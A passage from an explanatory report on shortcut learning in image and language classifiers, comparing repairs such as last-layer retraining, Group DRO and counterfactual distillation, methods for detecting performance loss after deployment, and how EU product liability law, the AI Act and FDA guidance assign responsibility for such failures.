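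So the network could still learn the right features from the original photographs. This doesn't rule out the training data as a cause, because the old last layer had learned its weights from unbalanced data, and Kirichenko and colleagues needed balanced data to replace them.

The right features may also have come from pretraining, since the networks in the table had all learned from large general collections of images or text before being trained on the task. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reports that with a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer on edited bird photographs gave 95.7% accuracy in the worst group, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. With a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, against 71.3% from retraining the whole network. Alavi concludes that the second network had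 never learned to represent the animals properly.

The two tests used different images and different numbers of shortcuts, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference in results. Kirichenko and colleagues also found usable features in networks trained from scratch, except when the shortcut was perfect and much simpler than the intended feature. Last-layer retraining can therefore help locate the fault. If it works, the network had already learned the right features but weighted them badly. The problem is probably in the earlier layers if retraining fails despite enough balanced data.

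### Changing the data or the training objective

Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, compared the effects of data and training objective. Their networks outlined the bird in a photograph and named its type. When background and bird agreed in 95% of training images, one standard network assigned the wrong type to 12.6% of the bird's pixels. A balanced training set of the same size reduced this error to 5.7%. On the unbalanced set, Group DRO and two other changes to training reduced it only from 12.6% to 11.7%.

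Here the data mattered far more than the objective, whereas margin control had produced larger gains without new data. The comparison also favours the data view because the researchers made their photographs by pasting birds onto backgrounds. They could create as many exceptions as they wanted, but a hospital can't produce more X-rays of untreated patients with collapsed lungs on request.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repairs under conditions closer to that. Most of its training sets had 800 images, with eight in each of the smallest groups, and the cue matched the answer in up to 98% of cases. The study used nine versions of five image collections and averaged accuracy over the groups.

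Counterfactual knowledge distillation performed best in six of the nine. In this method, a generative model edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit altered only an irrelevant cue, and the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

| Average accuracy over groups | Before repair | New last layer | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
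|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square (artificial) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces with a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Breast tissue, less skewed version | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

Last-layer retraining did much worse here than in Kirichenko's tests, partly because the researchers reused training images instead of holding some back, so that every method had the same data. The network had already fitted most of those images perfectly, so it had little left to learn from them. On the follicles, where there were 93 images per group instead of eight, the method did almost as well as the best one.

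The counterfactual method also had the advantage of information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Bender is one of the method's developers. The method did not help with the less skewed breast tissue images, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Delzer and Bender describe two practical obstacles that may matter more than the ranking. All the other methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. An automated tool produced usable labels in only five of the nine versions, and in one small group only 20% of its labels were right. The validation sets contained only two images from each of the smallest groups, so a single image could change a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, and the researchers had little basis for choosing between settings.

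### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Most of these tests involve one known cue, but real images contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset of urban and country cars with two cues. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of training images. They then applied Group DRO with labels for one cue or both.

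| Accuracy lost when the unusual part is | Background only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. A developer who tested only for the background would have judged the second model a success.

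Alavi's analysis of a simplified linear model suggests that removing the first cue can increase errors from the second even if the model relies on the second no more than before. Each cue adds to the score for the right answer when it agrees with that answer and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the car itself contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. When only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. If the developers remove the background's influence, the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. The object still subtracts 2.5, but the background no longer offsets it.

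By the same arithmetic, the worst case improves from −3.5 to −0.5 when both cues are misleading. In this simplified model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group, and developers can stop removing shortcuts once the intended feature outweighs the remaining ones combined. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with a misleading background and a watermark. Training on edited backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

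However, edited data has to be correct. When 5% of the edits in that test also swapped the bird without changing the label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Edits made by a generative model seldom damaged the bird, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the background.

The improvement in the worst case also may not extend to a group that nobody has identified. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that optimising for the worst of the known groups does not directly protect an omitted one. For at least one choice of omitted group, the method either offers no advantage over ordinary training or can leave that group worse off. Steinmann and colleagues similarly criticise the usual tests of repairs for confirming only that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that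 it now uses features relevant to the task.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Li and colleagues tested whether starting from a large model trained on a vast collection of data prevents shortcut learning. They used a shortcut they had discovered in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar watermark to every test photograph, then measured how far overall accuracy fell and how much better the models became at recognising cartons.

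| Network | Training images | Overall loss | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.7 points | 40 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 6.2 points | 34 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million from the web | 4.9 points | 12 points |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 2 billion from the web | 3.6 points | 16 points |

The first two networks learned from the same photographs, so the data can't explain why one lost 26.7 points and the other 6.2. The second network is larger and has a different design, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The second network still used the watermark to recognise cartons almost as much as the first did.

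The CLIP models, trained on images and captions from the web, used the watermark less. But increasing the data from 400 million images to 2 billion and using a larger network did not reduce the gain on cartons, which went from 12 to 16 points. That difference is only two photographs, so it doesn't show that the shortcut grew stronger. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in the web collection too, so adding more data from the same kind of source had also added more examples of the same correlation.

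Large models can also rely less on one shortcut but more on another. Li and colleagues took a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and trained only a new last layer on ImageNet. It handled drawings and other unusual renderings much better than an ImageNet-only network, but random backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only network. When they retrained the whole network, the drop was 4.4 points. Both versions used the same pretraining data, so the result depended on how they adapted the model.

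These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Scale weakened some shortcuts in the older models without removing them, but the results don't show how strongly today's largest models rely on such cues.

Language models have the same difficulty with words. In the sentence-pair task in Kirichenko's table, the kind of task that UNMASK examined, words such as "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions. Alavi tried to repair a model for the same task by training it on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.7% on a separate test designed to expose reliance on superficial sentence structure, where guessing gives 50%.

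Many users now adapt a language model without retraining it, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in this setting, lists the interaction of several shortcuts as an open problem, which is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. Steinmann and colleagues wrote in the same year that it was still unclear how to remove shortcuts from models that one group pretrains on general data and another adapts to a task. The second group may have no access to the pretraining data, which the first group may have to curate without knowing the task.

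## Whether monitoring catches the failure in time

If developers can't remove every shortcut before release, the people who use a model have to notice when one starts to cause mistakes. Those who blame these mistakes on the change in conditions at deployment therefore recommend monitoring, but monitoring helps only if it detects the failure before many people are harmed.

### What a team can watch

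A monitoring team can watch a model's inputs, its outputs, or how its predictions compare with what turns out to be true.

Inputs and outputs are available as soon as the model runs, so checking them takes little more than storage and computing time. Input checks compare recent images or records with a reference set, usually after compressing each one into a short list of numbers. Output checks make the same comparison for the model's answers, such as the share of patients it classifies as ill. Neither check requires labels (the correct answers), but a change in inputs or outputs doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

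Checking predictions against outcomes measures accuracy directly, but it requires labels. A hospital can pay radiologists to reread a sample of images, or wait for later tests to confirm each diagnosis.

In the marker example, most of the obvious quantities stay the same:

| | Development | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a marker | 50% | 50% |
| Images with lung findings | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 50% |
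| Patients model A calls ill | 50% | 50% |
| Marker and findings agree | 81.5% | 50% |
| Model A is right | 95% | 50% |

A team that tracked markers, findings, illness or positive answers separately would find nothing wrong. Model A gives only two answers, each half the time in both settings, so analyzing its outputs alone could not reveal the problem.

A check that compares markers with findings could catch the failure. Suppose the team looks at 50 images and raises an alarm if the two cues disagree in at least 17. The chance of a false alarm under development conditions would be less than 1%, and so would the chance of missing the change. But the team would have to record both cues, and would have little reason to record markers unless someone suspected they mattered.

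Whether monitoring catches the failure also depends on the reference set. At the later hospitals, where marking practice never changed, comparing new images with each site's own earlier ones would reveal nothing. Comparing them with the development images could reveal the problem, but images differ between hospitals in so many ways that this check might raise an alarm at every new site.

### Drift alarms on chest X-rays

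Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested alarms of this kind on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They compared older and newer images using a compressed version of each image, their model's outputs for 14 abnormalities, or both. A statistical test then estimated how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed.

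COVID-19 caused a real shift in the data in 2020. The combined check detected it after a delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. The result is less encouraging for detecting shortcut failures, because the check flagged a change that did little measurable harm to the model's performance on its 14 labels.

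They also created artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined check detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase in male patients. With 500, it missed every increase they tried, up to 50%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an alarm indicates harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and ran two public models on the results. A check on the models' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a check on their outputs in 52%. With unaltered images, false alarms occurred in 3% to 7% of tests.

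The researchers then changed the internal features in directions that the models' final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The feature check raised an alarm all six times and the output check never did. A feature alarm can therefore correctly detect a change in the data without showing whether the model's answers have got worse.

The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to one measure of harm, the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), but a poor guide to losses in AUC. It would also fail completely for model A, whose average prediction doesn't change. Both public models performed below the researchers' own minimum standard, though two more models reproduced the main distinction between detectable and harmful changes.

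### Looking for harm without labels

Other methods are meant to ignore harmless changes in the data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which measures disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. Training produces a range of plausible weights for the model's last layer. D3M draws many versions from that range and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. Repeating this on familiar data shows how much disagreement is normal. After deployment, D3M raises an alarm when this rate is higher than in 90% of those trials.

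The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm on batches from three datasets where the model was known to do worse.

| | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs, newly collected test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node tissue, another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points even at 50 cases. D3M raised few alarms on hospital ward records from several years in which a model for predicting deaths lost little accuracy. It did raise alarms when the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones.

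Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, but only if the correct answer for a given input stays the same, which rules out concept shift. The marker example violates this assumption. The idealised method compares only versions that do well enough on development data. No other rule based on the two cues matches model A's 95%, so if the method required that level, it would have nothing to compare with A and would never raise an alarm.

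If the lung findings always matched the diagnosis, model B would score 100% in development and the method would include it. Disagreement between A and B would then rise from 5% to 50%. Disagreement can therefore reveal a shortcut when another rule fits the development data equally well, but it may miss a shortcut that fits those data better than any other available rule.

A model's confidence is another possible signal. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of development cases below it equals the model's error rate. They then use the share of new cases below that threshold to estimate the error rate on new data. For one network, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on re-collected ImageNet photographs, but by 7 to 18 points when categories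 contained kinds of objects absent from training.

They also prove that the method works in a simple case where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes, provided the model gives some weight to a stable feature that fully determines the answer. Model A gives the findings no weight, so its confidence is the same for every image and the estimate would stay at 95%. A model that combined both cues into probabilities that were accurate on the development data would give some warning, but too little, because its average confidence would fall from 95% to 88% while its accuracy fell to 50%.

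### Why no method without labels works for every shift

A model can work in one hospital and fail in another even though both produce the same mix of images. Suppose markers are unrelated to illness at the first hospital, as in the original example. At the second, markers are still used as they were in the development hospitals, but another common condition has made the lung findings useless.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
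|---|---|---|
| Share of each of the four combinations of cues | 25% | 25% |
| Accuracy of model A (marker) | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy of model B (findings) | 85% | 50% |

Any method that uses only the development data, the model and the new images must give the same result for model A at both hospitals. More images wouldn't help, because the two hospitals differ only in which patients are ill. The joint check described earlier would raise an alarm at both, although A is still 95% accurate at the second.

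Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the kind of model, unlabelled data can determine a model's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one relationship between inputs and answers. Assuming covariate shift meets this condition for inputs that also occurred in development, because the old relationship still holds. Assuming that only the share of ill patients has changed can also meet it, but the same new images may then imply a different error rate than under covariate shift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example in which no amount of unlabelled data shows which of two features to trust.

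Training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes doesn't avoid the problem. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes such a method, but acknowledges that even an error predictor that works well on its training data may become unreliable after a shift, and that this is hard to detect without labels.

### How many labels are enough

A few labelled images can show whether a model is failing even when thousands of unlabelled ones can't. In 20 cases with confirmed diagnoses, model A would make one mistake on average under development conditions and ten at the later hospitals. An alarm set at four or more mistakes would go off falsely in less than 2% of 20-case batches under development conditions and miss the failure in about 0.1% of batches at the later hospitals.

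Smaller losses are much harder to detect. If marking practice changed only on a ward with 5% of the patients, A's overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 92.75%. Unless the team checked that ward separately, a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 650 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the general point that averages can hide a decline among particular patients.

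*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a deployed model's error rate from a few true labels and many guesses by another model. The method estimates the error rate from the guesses, then uses the true labels to correct for the guesses' average bias. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the guesses are inaccurate, but better guesses lead to earlier alarms.

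In one test, researchers gradually added noise to photographs. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. A method using both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A method without labels never raised an alarm during the test.

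Even the fastest alarm came about 2,560 images after the error passed the limit. The method tracks average error since monitoring began, so earlier good results dilute recent bad ones. It also limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, to 25% in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. A sudden 45-point drop like model A's would be easier to detect than this gradual one.

### Late labels and outcomes changed by the model

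Monitoring can use labels only once they arrive. If a hospital reads 20 images a day and takes 30 days to confirm a diagnosis, about 600 patients receive a prediction before the first day's diagnoses are confirmed. At the later hospitals, model A would make about 210 more mistakes on those patients than model B. A hospital can avoid this harm by collecting the first labels during local validation, before anyone acts on the predictions.

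A delay in detecting failure matters less when performance declines slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records in which models for predicting deaths remained effective for more than a year. But a new X-ray machine could make a shortcut fail in a day.

Labels can also be unreliable if the model influences them. If radiologists begin to trust model A and copy its answers into their reports, labels taken from those reports will match its answers even when they are wrong. If the hospital orders further tests only for patients the model flags as ill, the hospital will discover the false alarms but not the missed cases.

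Acting on a model's predictions can change the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. It now treats only those a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups.

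Monitoring can also make a useful model look faulty. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If the warning leads doctors to prevent it with fluids and drugs, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A team that looked only at accuracy might then switch off a model that was helping patients. Epic's sepsis alerts could likewise affect which patients counted as having sepsis.

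Measuring performance only among patients who received standard care is a partial remedy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that teams can do this without estimating each patient's chance of treatment if they compare predictions with outcomes among patients with similar characteristics. This still requires assumptions about why some patients received extra treatment. If doctors gave the sickest patients extra treatment for reasons missing from the records, the comparison could be misleading.

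### What to do after an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify what caused the data to change. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that the same change can come from a different population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. If the software is at fault, retraining would only adapt the model to broken inputs. The paper's method reproduces both kinds of change on older, labelled data to estimate how well the model now performs and how much repairing the inputs would help. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

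When the problem is in the model, a team can stop using it, restrict it, recalibrate it or retrain it. Stopping is the safest choice for model A at the later hospitals, where it does no better than guessing. Restricting it to images where the marker and findings agree would make it right 85% of the time but leave out half the patients. It would also require identifying the findings reliably, and a hospital that could do that could use model B for everyone.

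Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities or decision threshold without changing what it has learned. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites revealed a shift that required a new threshold. The run covered 9,266 cases and did not affect anyone's care. Recalibration could not fix model A, because half the patients are ill whether or not there is a marker, so the correct probability for every image would be 50%.

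Retraining can replace the rule itself, but it needs enough new data. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that refitting a model with many adjustable parameters can make it worse if the new data contains too few of the events it predicts. A simpler update may then be safer.

Retraining can also install a new shortcut. Suppose that after the alarm the hospital stops using markers and starts taking a second X-ray of patients who look seriously ill, with the word "repeat" printed on the image. The team retrains the model on each patient's latest image, and the word agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time. The lung findings are right only 85% of the time, so the best rule for the new data is to follow the word. A test on held-out images would show accuracy recovering from 50% to 90%. But first X-rays never carry the word, so the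 model would classify all of them as healthy.

Experiments with breast MRI scans show that this risk is realistic. *SpurBreast* (2025) built training sets in which non-clinical features of the scans were correlated with the diagnosis. Models trained on the strongest of these correlations relied on them and did badly on unbiased test data. Models trained without them performed about as well in testing as in validation. Weaker correlations, such as one with menopausal status, reduced test performance less.

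Automating the response would make such mistakes easier to overlook. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a system developed with records from seven hospitals. It combines alarms that need no labels with continual learning, in which a model keeps training on new data. If the new data contains a shortcut, each update could strengthen the model's reliance on it.

A retrained model needs the same checks as a new one. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends altering the suspected cue, scanning the same material on different machines, and testing at outside hospitals.

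### Changes nobody foresaw

Unlike checks before release, monitoring can catch failures caused by events that nobody could have put in a test. For example, no hospital could have collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients in 2018. A team that measures outcomes can also discover that a model is failing without knowing which cue is responsible.

This defence works well for a cue that was valid at release but later stopped being valid. In the earlier case of the replaced X-ray machine, the hospitals had about seven months to notice before model A became the worse choice overall. A team that received labels after 30 days and reviewed them every week would easily notice in time, but a team that reviewed them once a year might not.

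The defence is much weaker at hospitals where the marker was never informative. Model A provided no earlier benefit there to offset its mistakes, so the harm grows every day until the alarm.

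## How law and regulators assign the duty to act

If model A classifies an ill patient as healthy, the patient may go untreated and later seek compensation. A court might then have to decide whether the model was defective when its developers released it or became defective later. Regulators face the same question earlier, when they decide what developers must do before release and what they must do after it.

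### Liability for a defect present at release

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 made that date one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 law. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so a patient doesn't have to show that the developers were careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain its articles), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

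People can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not create liability by themselves, so someone denied a loan because a bank's model relied on a shortcut would have to use other law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts judge this by what the general public may expect, taking into account the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a patient could not win just by pointing to model B.

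At the later hospitals, A misses half of the ill patients and does no better than guessing overall, so a court would probably find it defective. The court would not need to decide whether the training data or the learning method produced the shortcut, because the developers are liable to the patient for both.

Narrowing a model's claimed scope protects its developers only if they could not reasonably have foreseen its use elsewhere. This would apply even if A's developers had offered it only to the hospitals where they built it. Foreseeable use includes any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour, and according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

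### A change after release

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence would matter in the earlier case, where the development hospitals replace an X-ray machine and the markers no longer indicate illness. The developers would argue that model A was safer than model B until the hospitals changed their practice. The patient would argue that model A had relied on the markers from the start and that the new machine only activated a dormant fault.

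The directive defines a defect by a lack of safety rather than by the rule a model has learned, which favours the developers. However, courts also consider a product's expected lifespan. A patient could reasonably argue that hospitals routinely replace X-ray machines, so a model that fails after a replacement was never safe enough.

When the defect arose may not matter if the developers can still update the model. Under European Union law, a manufacturer cannot use that timing as a defence when the defect is due to software within its control or to the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A court may also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, not only the day of release.

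The article is worded more broadly than the recitals, which discuss missing updates mainly in connection with security flaws. The recitals also state that the directive creates no duty to supply updates, and that a manufacturer is not liable if an update is missing because the owner did not install it. Developers who can replace A remotely therefore have a stronger financial reason to monitor it than developers who sold a fixed copy.

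The directive also makes it unnecessary to divide the loss between the model and the shift when compensating the patient. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. The hospitals' new marking practice would therefore not reduce what A's developers owe, although national law might let the developers recover part of it from the hospitals.

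A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining could count as a substantial modification if it changed the model's performance in a way the developer had not foreseen and increased the risk. The hospital that retrained model A on images with the word "repeat" might then be liable for the new shortcut.

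### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter that A's developers never thought about markers. Researchers had already documented hospital markers as shortcuts, and adding and erasing markers would have exposed A's reliance on them.

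This is stricter than asking what a careful developer could have suspected from the facts at hand. The defence is more likely to succeed if no known check would detect the shortcut, as with the slight change in texture from one ward's scanners described earlier. But the recitals refer to knowledge during the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, so if a new test or monitoring data revealed the shortcut in that time, the developers could probably no longer rely on the defence.

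*Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, a legal article written while the directive was still a proposal, describes this defence as one of the most problematic parts of adapting product liability to digital products. EU countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest. The same undiscoverable shortcut could therefore lead to compensation in one EU country but not another.

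### What a patient must prove

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because the developers hold most of the evidence, a patient who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order them to disclose it. If they don't comply, the court presumes the product is defective. The recitals extend disclosure to documents that a defendant must compile from available evidence but do not mention new experiments. It is unclear whether a court could use these rules to make the developers run the most direct test, which would be to rerun A with the markers erased.

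A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. One missed diagnosis is unlikely to count as an obvious malfunction, because even a sound model misses some patients. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The Council of the European Union's text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and patients do not have to explain how the system works. The developers may contest any of these presumptions.

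The marker example shows why proving causation is not enough. At both the later hospitals and the development hospitals, 85% of the ill patients whom model A misses have visible lung findings, so model B would have caught their disease. But at the development hospitals, model A misses only 5% of ill patients, while model B would miss 15%. A patient can therefore show that another model would have given the right diagnosis without showing that model A was defective.

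### Data quality under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the duty on data quality. Providers (the companies that develop a system or have it developed) must examine where their data came from, what they assume it measures, which biases could affect health or safety, and what is missing. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and must reflect the setting where the system will be used as far as that purpose requires.

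Meeting this duty would have exposed the separate sources behind the early COVID-19 datasets. The duty would also apply to model A if its developers offered it to hospitals in general, because the development images do not reflect how other hospitals place markers. The test images would fail for the same reason, so the article covers the complaint about training data and part of the complaint about ordinary tests.

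However, the same images could satisfy Article 10 if the developers offered A only to the development hospitals, because the marker's link with illness is real there. Good data also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a good rule. In Puli's artificial task, the data contained a perfect stable feature, and the model still used the shortcut. Article 10 regulates the data and not what a model learns from it, although other parts of the Act deal with accuracy and robustness.

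### Monitoring under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system may supply the data, but the provider must set up the monitoring, which must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, one aim is to let providers take corrective action in time.

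Article 72 doesn't specify what to measure, how often, or how large a decline requires action, and it doesn't expressly require providers to collect confirmed diagnoses. A provider could therefore choose to monitor, for example, the share of patients A classifies as ill, which would miss A's failure at the later hospitals. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

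### When the high-risk duties begin

None of this yet binds providers of high-risk systems in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed by their use, such as those in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry group MedTech Europe, confirms that medical devices remain subject to the requirements, although the group tried to have the devices moved to a separate regime. The later date would therefore apply to Model A.

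Article 72 is outside the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The monitoring is also meant to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet.

Systems already on the market when the requirements begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If A reached the market before August 2028 and its design stayed the same, its developers might never have to show that its training data met Article 10. Redesigning A to remove the shortcut could bring it under the full requirements, which gives them a reason to leave the shortcut in place. Product liability gives them a reason to remove it, at least if the new directive covers A, because developers who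 can update an unsafe model and don't may have to pay for the harm.

The duties could also change before they take effect. The Commission can limit some of them where product law already gives equal protection. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a further proposal from December 2025 to make medical device law the main framework for medical AI.

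### The US approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. A manufacturer that wants to keep improving an AI device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

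A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA says the methods should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the legal requirements.

For model A, a plan could allow retraining on images from each new hospital, which would produce model B without months of further review. But if the plan's tests used only held-out images from the same hospital, the version that relied on the word "repeat" would pass. The plan would have to require tests on images in which suspected cues and the diagnosis disagree. It would also help only with repairs that the manufacturer had foreseen.

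Regulation of performance in use is less settled. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which measures, data sources and monitoring tools organisations already use, and what should trigger a closer investigation. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was neither draft nor final guidance and did not propose a change in policy.

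The request focuses on "drift", meaning changes in patients, clinical practice or inputs that may reduce performance. This definition fits the replaced X-ray machine well, but not the later hospitals in the original example, where A fails from the first day.

### Where the burden falls

| | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Articles 10 and 72 | FDA device review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | The patient proves defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | The provider documents its data practices and monitoring | The manufacturer provides reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
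| When | After harm | Before release and throughout use | Before sale, including for planned changes |
| Evidence that would expose model A | Its error rate at hospitals like the patient's | Development images that do not reflect marking practice elsewhere | Tests on images from hospitals with other marking practices |
| Position on 5 December 2026 | Covers products reaching the market from 9 December 2026 | High-risk duties for medical devices begin in August 2028 | Change-plan guidance is final but not binding |

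The EU regimes will eventually reinforce each other. Once Article 10 applies to medical devices in August 2028, a patient who shows that a provider broke it could argue that it is a mandatory safety rule and ask the court to presume a defect. The provider would then have to show that the model was safe despite the poor data.

No court has yet decided a shortcut case under the new directive, because the directive does not cover any product already on the market. No authority has enforced the AI Act's high-risk data requirements either, because they have not begun to apply. A claim over a shortcut is possible under older product liability or negligence law, but a ruling on one could be hard to recognise, since a court can find a product unsafe without identifying the cue the product relied on. Under the new directive, EU countries must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts,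 and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Cases that settle or end in the first court will not have to appear there.
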